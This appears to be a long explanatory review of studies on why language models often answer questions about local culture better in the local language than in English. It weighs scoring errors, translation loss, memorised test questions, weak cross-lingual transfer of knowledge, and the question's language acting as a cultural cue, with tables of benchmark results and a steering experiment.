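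If weaker models have a hidden advantage, it should appear as their command of the language improves. In the four model families that Zhang and colleagues compared, LocalGap rose with model size steeply for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gently for Gemma 3 and hardly at all for Qwen 3. The four commercial models lost the least ability on neutral questions, and most of their LocalGaps were positive. But larger models also know more local facts, so these results don't isolate the effect of better command of the language.

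Five models that developers had trained further on one language provide a closer test. "Others" is the average for general-purpose models in the same language:

| Model (language) | GlobalGap | Others | LocalGap | Others | KnowledgeGap | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B (Greek) | −0.44 | −0.77 | +0.39 | −0.26 | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| Meltemi-7B (Greek) | −0.47 | −0.77 | +0.48 | −0.26 | +0.94 | +0.50 |
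| Bielik-Minitron-7B (Polish) | −0.41 | −0.66 | +0.75 | +0.11 | +1.16 | +0.76 |
| PersianMind (Persian) | −0.55 | −0.89 | +0.14 | −0.04 | +0.69 | +0.85 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B (Arabic) | −0.23 | −0.75 | +0.31 | −0.05 | +0.54 | +0.70 |

All five models had a positive LocalGap and lost less ability on neutral questions than other models did. The three Greek and Polish models also had a larger KnowledgeGap, so their extra training probably taught them local facts as well as more of the language. Their results therefore can't show that an advantage existed before that training.

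The Persian and Arabic models are more informative because their KnowledgeGap was slightly smaller than other models'. Their better results on local questions therefore seem to come from better command of the language, as the idea of a hidden advantage predicts. The Persian figure is based on 185 questions and could easily be due to chance, but the Arabic figure is based on 999. Even so, AceGPT, the Arabic model, was compared with other models rather than with the same model before its extra training, so it may differ from them in more than its Arabic.

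## How much of the gap could the tests themselves produce?

Translation and guessing can distort Zhang and colleagues' subtraction, and a simple comparison of scores in two languages can also mislead. A model might recall a fact equally well in Korean and English and still score higher in Korean. The scoring software may fail to parse its English reply, or the English answer list may lack the spelling it used. Translation may have changed the question, or the Korean question and its answer may have been in the model's training data. Unequal prompts, like those Ying and colleagues used, can also create a gap in scores.

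### Replies that the software can't read

The largest mother tongue effect in MultiLoKo, +24.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was nearly four times the next largest, but it was an error. When the prompt asked in English for just a name or a number, Claude reasoned at length, and the software couldn't find the answer in its reply. This happened only in English. Claude's published scores imply that it was marked right on about 28% of the local questions in their own languages and 3% of the same questions in English.

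Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left Claude out of their results on transfer between languages. The other ten models have an average mother tongue effect of 1.6 points. Including Claude would have raised the average to 3.7.

Several smaller problems affected other models. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 began most of their English replies with "answer is", and chat models often ended Japanese replies with the polite verb "desu". The software now removes both. The researchers discovered late that the software wasn't removing Urdu punctuation, which particularly affected GPT-4o and Gemini. If these problems hadn't been corrected, the English one would have raised the measured in-language advantage, while the Japanese and Urdu ones would have lowered it.

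Full-sentence answers probably don't explain the remaining effect. Hupkes and Bogoychev also tried accepting any reply that contains the reference answer, and found no new patterns.

Multiple-choice tests have fewer of these failures, but they don't eliminate them. In INCLUDE-2.0, the model is told to put the letter of its answer inside a tag. At first Romanou and colleagues counted only replies in that format. After looking at how models replied, they added steps to recover letters written in other ways, and scored anything still unreadable as wrong. They report how many replies each step recovered, but combine the two languages, so the figures don't show whether more answers were lost in one language than in the other.

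### Right answers that aren't on the list

One BLEND question is about the holiday on which families get together. Four Iranians named the new year and five Azerbaijanis named Novruz, which is the same spring festival. In the examples Myung and colleagues published, the English answer is "new year" for Iran and "novruz" for Azerbaijan. A reply of "Nowruz", the usual English spelling, matches neither. Four people from Assam named momos as a popular street food, but the English version of their answer is "dumpling".

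The full lists may accept more answers, since reviewers also collected variant wordings. But a missing English variant, such as "tanghulu" for candied haw, lowers only the English score.

In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many correct answers strict matching can miss. They asked six models 3,471 English questions about India, each with an answer of one to five words, and scored the same replies in two ways. The strict method required the exact reference answer to appear somewhere in the reply, ignoring capitalization. The looser method used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge the replies, accepting paraphrases and alternative spellings.

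| Model | Exact wording (%) | Judge (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 86.9 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 37.8 | 60.1 | 22.3 |
| Sarvam 30B | 27.7 | 48.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 41.1 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 35.4 | 17.2 |

Spelling accounts for only part of the difference. One reference answer is "Waghnakh", a clawed weapon whose name English writers also spell as two words. But another is "93 seats", so strict matching rejects a plain "93", and a third is the date "17-10-2000", which can be written in other formats. The judge may also have been too lenient. Strict matching would miss correct answers in Hindi or Tamil too, so it would affect the in-language advantage only if it missed more in one language than in the other.

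On BLEND, GPT-4's advantage in the local language averaged 11.0 points for Spain, Mexico and Indonesia, where many foods keep their local spelling in English. It averaged 5.4 points for China, the two Koreas, Iran, Greece and Algeria, whose languages use other scripts, so local names have to be respelled in English. If spelling were the main cause of the advantage, it should be larger for the second group. GPT-4's strong Spanish may account for some of the difference, so this is only weak evidence against the spelling explanation.

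Multiple-choice questions avoid matching errors. Across BLEND's countries, the correlation between models' average scores on English short-answer questions and on multiple-choice questions was 0.98. Matching errors therefore don't seem to change which countries models know best. But the correlation could be just as high if matching errors lowered every country's score by the same number of points. The multiple-choice set also leaves out questions on which every respondent gave a different answer.

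Stronger evidence comes from tests that use multiple choice in both languages, where matching errors can't produce a gap. On two such tests, INCLUDE-2.0 and Kang and Kim's, the stronger models still did better in the local language than in English.

A judge can reduce matching errors in short-answer tests if it is equally strict in both languages. *MSQA* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts aliases and transliterations but rejects answers that contradict the reference. People checked a sample of its decisions, and the results are broken down by language, which would reveal whether the judge was more lenient in English. The judge used by Jain and colleagues can favor English because it rejects any reply that is not in the language of the question. For example, a correct English answer to a Tamil question gets no credit.

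### Questions that change in translation

BLEND's respondents answered the questions in their own languages, not in English. Myung and colleagues print six of the questions in every language. In at least three of the 84 non-English versions, the question is noticeably different from the English one:

| Place | English question | Question in the local language | Listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | What street food do people like? | What traditional dishes do people like? | Couscous, chakhchoukha, rishta |
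| Northern Nigeria | What do families with a child like to do on weekends? | What household chore do children most like doing on weekends? | Sweeping, washing |
| North Korea | What is the most important perk for employees? | Which matters most: social provisions, commendations or holidays at a resort? | All three |

In each case the answers fit the local-language version of the question better. A model that correctly names an Algerian street food in English gets no credit, because the answer list contains dishes that people mostly eat at home. The Korean version of the North Korean question includes the answers in its wording.

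Three in 84 would be about 18 of BLEND's 500 questions. Even if a model got all 18 right in the local language and wrong in English, they would add only 3.6 points to its in-language advantage. The sample is small, so this estimate is rough, and some places may have many more such questions than others. But the Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian versions of the six questions are all close to the English, and GPT-4's advantage was 6 to 14 points in the places that use those versions.

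Translation quality also affects scores. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared human translations of their questions with ones from Google Translate. All 11 models scored lower on the machine translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points and by 3.5 on average. The largest drop for one model in one language was 22 points, although models did better on the machine translations in Russian, Swedish and Urdu. The researchers suggest that poor translations made some questions impossible to answer.

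These results seem to be for questions translated out of English, because Claude's scores vary by far more than they could have if it had been answering in English. Translation into English may lose less, since translation systems have usually learned from more English than any other language. If the loss were similar, though, it could account for around half of the average in-language advantage in Kang and Kim's test, which also relied on Google's service. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost about 4.4 points to machine translation in MultiLoKo, and smaller versions of the same models had in-language advantages of 5 to 10 points in Kang and Kim's test. Machine translation can't account for MultiLoKo's own mother tongue effect in the same way, because people translated those questions into English.

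INCLUDE-2.0's region-agnostic questions, which need no local knowledge, offer another way to estimate the loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher on them in the original language, which is more than half its advantage on region-specific questions. The fraction is a little over a third for GPT-5.5 and about a fifth for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse in the original language on region-agnostic questions.

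Translation loss could be larger than these figures suggest, because any weakness the models have in the local language would hide part of it. But some of the 5.6 points may be a real benefit of the local language, for example if a physics question uses a national textbook's terms. GPT-5.5's translations may also be easier for it to interpret than for other models. Across all questions, Gemini scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 in the original languages, but the two were level in English.

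The loss is probably greatest for questions about language itself. GPT-5.5 was instructed to translate idioms by meaning instead of word for word, so a question about what a proverb means could lose the proverb or give away the answer. About 38,000 of INCLUDE-2.0's questions, or 17%, are about language or literature.

Romanou and colleagues don't report how many of these they count as region-embedded, but their country figures suggest the share could be large. Region-anchored and region-embedded questions make up 87% of the questions from Ghana and 83% of those from Nigeria, compared with 7% for Hungary and 5% for Israel. Schools in Ghana and Nigeria teach most subjects in English, so an exam in Ga or Tyap is probably about the language and its speakers' customs. Every language also counts equally in the averages, and 32 of the 91 are African.

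Every question has labels for both its subject and its type, so researchers could recalculate the advantage on region-embedded facts without language and literature.

### Questions the model has seen before

Exam papers and their answers often appear online, usually only in the original language. A model trained on a Korean exam could repeat the right answer in Korean without being able to use the fact in any other way. The English version would be new to the model because the researchers had only just translated it. The model would then do better on that question in Korean, even if it handled every other fact equally well in both languages.

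Memorisation can favour English too. Zhang and colleagues took their culture-neutral questions from an English exam that has been online for years. If models memorised those questions in English and the local questions in the local languages, both effects would make KnowledgeGap too high.

Memorised questions can't explain the results from newly written tests. Hupkes and Bogoychev used new questions that the models they tested would not have seen, as did Myung and colleagues, and the best models still did better in the local language. The models had probably read the Wikipedia pages behind many of MultiLoKo's questions, but learning a fact from an article is different from memorising a test question.

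This protection doesn't last once a test is public. Half of MultiLoKo's questions are still hidden, so researchers can use them to check newer models. If the mother tongue effect is much larger on the published half than on the hidden half, the model has probably memorised some of the published questions. In the original tests, the effect was the same size on both halves.

Models are more likely to have seen Kang and Kim's Chinese and Korean questions in training, because those questions came from tests that were already public. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' questions, which came from existing exam collections. In INCLUDE-2.0, about 22% of the questions came from public tests. For these alone to produce Gemini's 9.7-point advantage in the local language, Gemini would need to score about 44 points higher on them in that language than in English. That seems implausible, but the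 other 78% could also have been on exam websites, even if they were never in a published test for language models.

The region-agnostic questions also help test whether memorisation explains the gap. Schools put their physics and history exams online in the same way, so memorisation should raise local-language scores on both. It could explain the local-language advantage that strong models still have on region-embedded facts after the subtraction only if they had memorised region-embedded questions more often than region-agnostic ones.

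### A test that would avoid all four problems

Bilingual people from each country could write every question in both languages, starting in the local language for half the questions and in English for the other half. Translation loss would then affect both languages about equally. They would write culture-neutral questions the same way and leave out questions about spelling, grammar and wordplay. Multiple-choice options would give local names in both scripts, so models wouldn't have to recognise an unfamiliar spelling. The researchers would keep the questions private and report how many replies they couldn't read in each language.

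Other bilingual people from the country could then take the test, answering half the questions in each language so nobody sees the same question twice. Suppose they get 90% right in Korean and 86% in English. If they are fluent in both, most of that four-point gap probably comes from the wording. If a model scores six points higher in Korean, that leaves only about two points to explain. People's scores wouldn't reveal memorised questions or unreadable model replies, so the other precautions would still be necessary.

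## Is local knowledge learned in one language and poorly carried into another?

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. German websites often mention this and English ones rarely do, so a model might name Meister when asked in German but not in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev interpret their mother tongue effect the same way.

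The explanation assumes that text about local facts is mostly in the local language, and that models can use only part of what they learn from it when they answer in English. If English websites mentioned Meister as often as German ones do, or if models could use everything they learned in German when answering in English, asking in German wouldn't help.

### Are local facts mainly in local-language text?

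The questions in *MSQA* come from local sources in 11 languages, such as regional forums, folklore websites and Japan's national library. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. However, they chose these sources because English-centred training text tends to miss them, so the questions aren't a fair sample of local facts. They also checked only for readily available evidence, and a model may have read an English page that they didn't find.

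Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, avoided the second problem by counting how often a small model's own training text mentioned particular people, places and other subjects:

| Subjects | Median mentions in English text | Median mentions in Persian text |
|---|---|---|
| 113 from the Persian-speaking world | 284 | 40,000 |
| 324 known worldwide | 196,000 | 35,000 |

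Subjects from the Persian-speaking world appeared about 140 times as often in the model's Persian training text as in its English training text, although the English text was three times as long. The researchers chose subjects that appear fairly often in Persian text, so the difference may be smaller for obscure ones. The count may also have missed some English spellings of Persian names.

If training text matters, a model trained on more French should answer more questions about France correctly. On the 84 French questions in *MSQA*, the French-oriented CroissantLLM scored 13.1% (11 correct) and Qwen3-1.7B, a general model of the same size, scored 3.6% (three correct). This is weak evidence because the counts are small and the two models also differ in design.

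The contrast is stronger for a version of Doubao 2.0 Pro, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. It scored 55.7 on the Chinese questions, about a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 30.9 on the Thai ones, where Gemini scored 71.0. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models from a region have a larger advantage in its language.

### Why did translation into English still help?

Translating the questions into English raised the average score from 21.1 to 25.5, when it should have lowered it if English text contains so few of these facts. Web search removed the difference, with averages of 25.9 in the original languages and 25.8 in English.

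The models may have learned some of the facts from local text, been able to use them in English, and understood the English questions better, which would be successful transfer. The score of 21.1 is lower than the accuracy of any of the 21 models in the main test, so it may come from weaker models, which usually do better in English.

The way the researchers selected questions could also have favoured English. They tried each question on three models and flagged it for possible revision or replacement if the models answered correctly too often. If they did this in the original language, they would have removed questions that were easy in Thai, for example, but kept some that were hard in Thai and easy in English. Also, 220 of the 1,064 questions are about language and expression, and translating such questions can make them easier.

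The result is therefore evidence that at least some local knowledge reaches English. The transfer could still be partial, as long as the models' better English outweighs the loss of knowledge that doesn't carry over.

### Before and after training on Basque

Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *BertaQA*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They compared Meta's Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Basque text, mostly news. They used 4,756 multiple-choice questions with three options each. About half are local, such as which area a Basque dance comes from, and the rest are global, such as who wrote the James Bond soundtrack. The questions were written in Basque, and professionals translated them into English.

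The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the Basque training. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Model size and questions | English, before | English, after | Basque, before | Basque, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, local | 41.5 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| 13B, local | 43.6 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 60.2 |
| 70B, local | 49.2 | 62.6 | 37.4 | 64.9 |
| 7B, global | 64.3 | 53.3 | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| 13B, global | 70.4 | 67.5 | 43.8 | 65.5 |
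| 70B, global | 77.7 | 73.6 | 54.2 | 72.2 |

Training on Basque text raised the three models' English scores on local questions by 6 to 13 points, so they could use some of the new knowledge in English. But all three then scored 1.7 to 3.6 points higher in Basque than in English on local questions, and 1.4 to 2.5 points higher in English than in Basque on global questions. We would expect this if each kind of knowledge remained a little easier to use in the language it came from.

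The gaps are small, however. Adjusted for guessing, the largest model's scores on local questions were about 47% in Basque and 44% in English. If the model learned most of the local answers from Basque text, it could also use most of that knowledge in English. Its weaker Basque may hide part of the difference, but correcting for this by subtracting the gap on global questions from the gap on local ones gives only 3.6 points.

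Professional translators put both sets of questions into English, so translation loss could explain why the sets favour different languages only if it were much worse for local questions. Another of the study's experiments suggests that it can be. When a machine translation system replaced the professionals, the largest model's score fell by 16 points on local questions and eight points on global ones.

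The study is also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and could barely answer Basque questions before the extra training. None of the models without that training did better in Basque than in English, even on local questions, although Claude 3 Opus came within a point. The researchers did not check which of the tested facts appeared in the Basque text.

Kang and Kim trained a newer Llama in Korean, and its English score barely changed. But the model may already have known the relevant facts in Korean, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

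### Facts with an article in only one language

Goldman and colleagues measured transfer in finished models. They found articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, wrote 384 questions from them with Gemini's help, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. People checked the questions and translations and added details a foreign reader would need. For instance, a question about the television series *Survivor* had to specify the Israeli version.

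The transfer score measures how often, across the 12 languages, a model correctly recalls facts it got right in the original language. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.8%, while Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5%. The score appears to include the original language, where it is 100% by definition, so a model with no transfer would still score about 8%.

Some of the losses may be bad luck. A model that gets a fact right only half the time would also miss it on many second attempts in the original language. Weak command of the other languages could matter as well, but further tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that it wasn't the main obstacle:

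| What the model received | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 62.3 |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4 |
| The name of the original language | 70.0 |
| The article's title in the original language | 75.8 |
| The relevant text in the original language | 96.0 |

When given the text, Gemini could almost always read about a fact in one language and answer in another. Its difficulty was in recalling facts from training. Telling Gemini which language the fact came from recovered 7.7 of the 33.7 points between the first and last rows, or about a quarter. If the language of a question helps only by showing which culture the question concerns, that hint should have recovered much more.

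*Where's Waldo?* extends the result to newer models, including GPT-5.5. The researchers gave the models two documents, only one of which contained the answer, and chose facts that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Commercial models generally found the answer whether or not the question was in that document's language. Three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points better when the languages matched, so some models still have trouble reading across languages.

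Larger models don't necessarily transfer a larger share of their knowledge between languages. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger scored only about seven points higher. The larger models got more questions right in both languages mainly because they could recall more facts in the original language. This may be why strong models can still do clearly better when asked in the local language. MultiLoKo's consistency score, which was below 50% for every model, also suggests that transfer is incomplete.

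### Facts associated with a country's language

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger effect in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They paired each of 13 languages with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia, and asked 14 open-weight models which country a person, city, festival or landmark came from. A question is "associative" if the right answer is the country paired with the question's language. For example, asking where Rashed Al Shashai comes from is associative in Arabic, because the answer is Saudi Arabia, but non-associative in English.

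The table gives average error rates in percent for each group of languages:

| Language of the question | Associative questions | Non-associative questions |
|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, French, Japanese | 3.8 | 29.8 |
| Hindi, Russian, Arabic, Greek | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili, Thai | 29.5 | 53.9 |

All 14 models made fewer errors on associative questions. Llama-3-70B, the best of them, had an error rate of 2.4% on associative questions and 9.9% on the other questions. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store much of their knowledge separately by language.

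But the definition makes associative questions easy to guess. Suppose a model knows the same 70% of the answers in every language and otherwise guesses the country associated with the question's language. It would get every associative question right and 30% of the others wrong, close to the figures in the first row, even though its knowledge transferred perfectly. The error rates alone therefore can't separate poor transfer from guessing based on language. It would help to check how often the models' wrong answers named the country associated with the question's language.

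### Experiments that control or trace the training text

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, could examine a model's training text directly, whereas the studies above infer its contents, because the developers of OLMo-7B had published it. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as that Paris is the capital of France, the researchers counted the documents in which both names appeared. The more often a fact appeared, the more likely the model was to recall it, with a correlation of 0.93 between the share recalled and the logarithm of the count. OLMo also recalled some facts that were rare in a given language, mostly ones that appeared often in English. This transfer was limited and mainly involved names.

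A correlation can't show that the text caused the model to learn the fact, since famous facts may be easier for other reasons. Oji and colleagues therefore removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts, then trained a small English model further on the remaining Persian text. The model then had to choose the true statement from five similar ones. For comparison, they trained another copy on the complete Persian text and a third on text with about as many unrelated sentences removed.

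| Persian text the model was trained on | Accuracy in Persian (%) | Share of facts right in English that were also right in Persian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| All of it | 46.6 | 59.7 |
| All except unrelated sentences | 47.2 | 61.6 |
| All except sentences about the subjects | 32.4 | 39.9 |

The complete text raised Persian accuracy by 20.6 points. Without the sentences about the subjects, the gain was only 6.4 points, even though the model had been given English text about the same subjects. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on the Persian sentences about them.

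Removing the sentences also removed every appearance of the names in Persian script, so the model may not have recognised them. When the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. But a model can't learn from a neutral sentence which English name a Persian one corresponds to, so unfamiliar names could still explain part of the failure.

Of the facts about globally known subjects that the model got right in English, it also got 41.5% right in Persian. For Persian subjects, the share was only 25.0%, or about six facts out of 24. Those 24 were only 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts, about what guessing would give, so the model had almost nothing to transfer. This comparison mainly supports the first premise, that English text contains little about local subjects.

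The experiment also tested transfer from English to Persian, whereas the in-language advantage depends on transfer in the other direction. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested both. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted documents about them into the training text of new bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. For a model trained on English and Arabic, they then fitted the formula

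accuracy in English = α + β₁ × (English appearances) + β₂ × (Arabic appearances).

The ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much an Arabic document about a fact helps the model answer in English, relative to an English document. Averaged over English and Arabic questions, it was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion, so 1,000 documents in the other language helped the larger model about as much as 59 in the language of the question. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that every document raises accuracy by the same amount, while in practice each extra document adds less.

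Gaber and colleagues trace much of the problem to tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model processes. English and Arabic share few of them. When the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, the model transferred no measurable knowledge between the copies. Replacing Arabic words with English dictionary equivalents, but keeping Arabic grammar and word order, raised the ratio to about 12.5% at both sizes. This is still far from 100%, so separate tokens are only part of the problem.

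Knowledge transferred much better from Basque to English in Llama 2. Basque and English share an alphabet, so many Basque names are spelled the same in both languages. Llama 2 was also already good at English before it was trained on Basque. Goldman and colleagues likewise found more transfer between languages that share a script.

If script matters this much, the in-language advantage should be larger for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. GPT-4's results on BLEND showed no such pattern, perhaps because it was weaker in those languages.

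### Why local facts may transfer worst

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, suggest why local facts may be especially hard to transfer. They trained models with only about two million parameters on birth and death records in two artificial languages. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had read them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

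Transfer was worse when the language of a sentence helped predict the answer. In real text, for example, a Spanish sentence about someone's birthplace is more likely to name a Spanish city than a German sentence is. A model can use this pattern before it has learned where each person was born, and it may then start to represent the two languages separately. To test this, the researchers added the same new facts in two ways. One made each city or year equally common in both languages, and the other increased the existing imbalance. Transfer was consistently worse when the imbalance grew, although neither method added facts that appeared in both languages.

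Local facts have this imbalance almost by definition. If large models learn in the same way, the link between a language and a culture could cause poor transfer, so the training-data explanation and the idea that language acts as a cue may not be fully separate. But the artificial languages were only sets of sentence templates, and names were spelled the same in both. The experiment therefore shows a possible cause, but not how much it matters in a real model.

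### What the explanation predicts

If the advantage comes from training text, it should depend on which language a fact appears in, not just on which place it concerns. Asking in Hausa would help with a Nigerian custom that Hausa websites describe, but not with a statistic that the government publishes only in English. If the local language helped only by indicating which culture the question was about, it should help with both.

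The existing results mostly fit the first prediction. The local language helped strong models much more with region-embedded facts than with region-anchored ones, and it didn't help Claude Opus 5 with official Nigerian statistics. Neither comparison is decisive. Region-anchored facts are also better known, so a cue has less room to help, and models know few Nigerian statistics in any language.

The explanation also predicts a language advantage for facts that belong to no culture, provided the model has read about them in only one language. Cultramive is an invented company, so asking about it in Arabic can't cue the model to the right culture. Gaber and colleagues' models still learned far more about such companies from documents in the language of the question than from documents in the other language. Translation loss in the test is also an unlikely cause, because it would have to depend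 on which language the researchers had happened to use for each fact.

The experiment doesn't show whether a model that fails in English has stored the fact in a form it can retrieve only when asked in Arabic, or in a form shared across languages that is harder to retrieve when asked in English. Either would make the model answer better in the language it learned the fact in.

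## Does the question's language tell the model which culture is meant?

Suppose someone asks a model what people eat at a wedding, without saying where. The model may describe a tiered white cake if the question is in English, and biryani and milk sweets if it is in Hindi. It could have information about both kinds of wedding in both languages, with the question's language changing only which setting it defaults to.

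According to the cue explanation for the in-language advantage, the model can use a local fact in any language, but a question in English leads it to answer for an American or generic setting, while a question in the local language indicates the local setting. If so, naming the country in the English question should remove the advantage.

To test this, researchers can ask the same questions in both languages, with and without the country's name. Then

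cue effect = (in-language advantage with no country named) − (in-language advantage with the country named).

Any advantage that remains when both versions name the country needs another explanation, provided the model actually uses the name.

### Questions that leave out the country

For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions that name no country but have different answers in different countries, such as what the emergency phone number is. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied answers for 49 countries and regions. The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

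A question's language is an imperfect cue to which culture is meant. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the replies included the American answer. If the models had given only local answers, about 26% would have matched the American one by coincidence. Usually the models added the American answer to a correct local one. Asked in Korean for an international dialling code, for instance, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one completely. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the American constitution.

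A question's language also can't show which country is meant when several countries share that language. Models favoured the more populous countries, so a question in Spanish was more likely to get Mexico's answer than Honduras's.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, asked seven models for open-ended texts of about 50 words on everyday subjects, such as a person having dinner, in 13 languages. Only some prompts named a country. Another model picked out the dishes, books, songs and other items in the texts, and software looked up each item's origin in Wikidata, a public database.

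The table shows what percentage of the items Llama 3.1-8B mentioned came from each country. Each figure in the two right-hand columns is the published share without a country name plus the published gain from adding one.

| Country (language) | No country named, local language | No country named, English | Country named, local language | Country named, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (Chinese) | 3.1 | 0.3 | 18 | 20 |
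| Japan (Japanese) | 8.9 | 0.0 | 22 | 22 |
| India (Hindi) | 4.4 | 0.0 | 13 | 17 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 3.9 | 0.0 | 9 | 13 |
| Iran (Persian) | 2.8 | 0.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Turkey (Turkish) | 5.6 | 0.0 | 18 | 13 |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the local language always produced more local items than English. When it did, English matched or beat the local language, as the cue explanation predicts, except in Turkey. For China, the local language's lead over English was 2.8 points (3.1 − 0.3) without the country named and −2 points (18 − 20) with it, so the cue effect is about 5 points.

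But mentioning Peking duck takes less knowledge than answering a question about China, and a model can do it by relying on stereotypes. Asked in English about an American reading a favourite book, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. Prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety, with an average of 26.5 different items compared with 23.6 in other languages, but there were many exceptions.

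English also doesn't always seem to make models assume an American setting. When the English prompts named no country, only 0.4% of the items in Llama's texts were American, while 3.8% were Italian. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) found that, without clues to the user's country, models that guessed a country chose the United States most often, yet they mostly gave measurements in metric units. English may therefore suggest a generic setting more than an American one.

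### Stating where the user lives

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "green", the usual colour in Japan, when asked for the colour of a pumpkin in Japan. The model could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to get it.

This example comes from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025). They gave seven models questions with two options, one of them American. A typical question was what the most common alcoholic drink is "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. They asked each question in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The other countries were France, Russia, Bangladesh and the United States. They then calculated what they call the explicit–implicit localization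 gap:

accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language without it.

The gap was usually more than 10 points, and it reached 68 points for the multilingual model Aya-8B in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points for Gemma 2-9B to 22 for Gemma 2-27B. Putting even a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question greatly reduced the gap.

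These figures overstate how much local knowledge the models failed to use. About 60% of the questions ask which name the user probably has or which city the user probably lives in. A model can't work that out without knowing the country, but once the prompt says "I live in Turkey", choosing between Chicago and Istanbul takes almost no local knowledge. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when the prompt gave no country, which seems reasonable.

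The table shows how often Gemma 2-9B chose the local answer, in percent. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the results of steering, an experiment on the model's internal activity.

| Questions | Language alone | Country stated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 100.0 | 79.7 |
| Names | 60.7 | 90.9 | 73.7 |
| Customs and laws, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 55.7 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
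| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75.2 | 86.0 | 76.9 |

Stating the country added 57 points on cities but only 11 on CulturalBench, which is closer to the factual tests that show an in-language advantage. The gap also comes from a comparison in which both the language and the information about the country change, so it shows that a stated country is a stronger cue than the language, but not whether the local language still helps when both versions name the country.

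Veselovsky and colleagues also ran a version with five options, one from each country. When no country was stated, Gemma chose the Bangladeshi answer 42% of the time in Bengali, but chose the matching country's answer only 23% to 29% of the time in French, Russian and Turkish. In English it chose the American answer 22% of the time, about what guessing would give. For this model, most of the languages were weak cues to which culture was meant, and English was barely a cue for American culture.

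### Steering a model towards a culture

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates that list. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded these numbers for prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The average difference between the two gave them a steering vector, v. They then asked questions that did not state the country and added a multiple of the vector to the numbers at one layer as Gemma 2-9B wrote its answer:

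new numbers = old numbers + αv,

where α sets the strength.

Steering made local answers more common on all four sets of questions, though never as common as stating the country did. A vector calculated only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%, so it represented something more general than Turkish names. Vectors calculated from English prompts also worked in the other languages.

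The researchers then averaged the vectors for all the countries except the one they were testing. On the five-option questions in Turkish, this average raised the share of Turkish answers from 29% to 44%, compared with 53% for Turkey's own vector and 84% when the prompt stated the country. Nothing in the averaged vector came from prompts about Turkey, so the model must have linked the question to Turkey through the language. The model seems able to connect a language with a culture, but it often seems to give that connection too little weight. The effect was much smaller in French, where the share rose only from 23% to 29%. The researchers report results for the layer and strength that worked best for each country, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

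On CulturalBench, stating the country added 11 points, while steering added less than two. Steering therefore changed which setting the model assumed more than it improved its answers to cultural questions.

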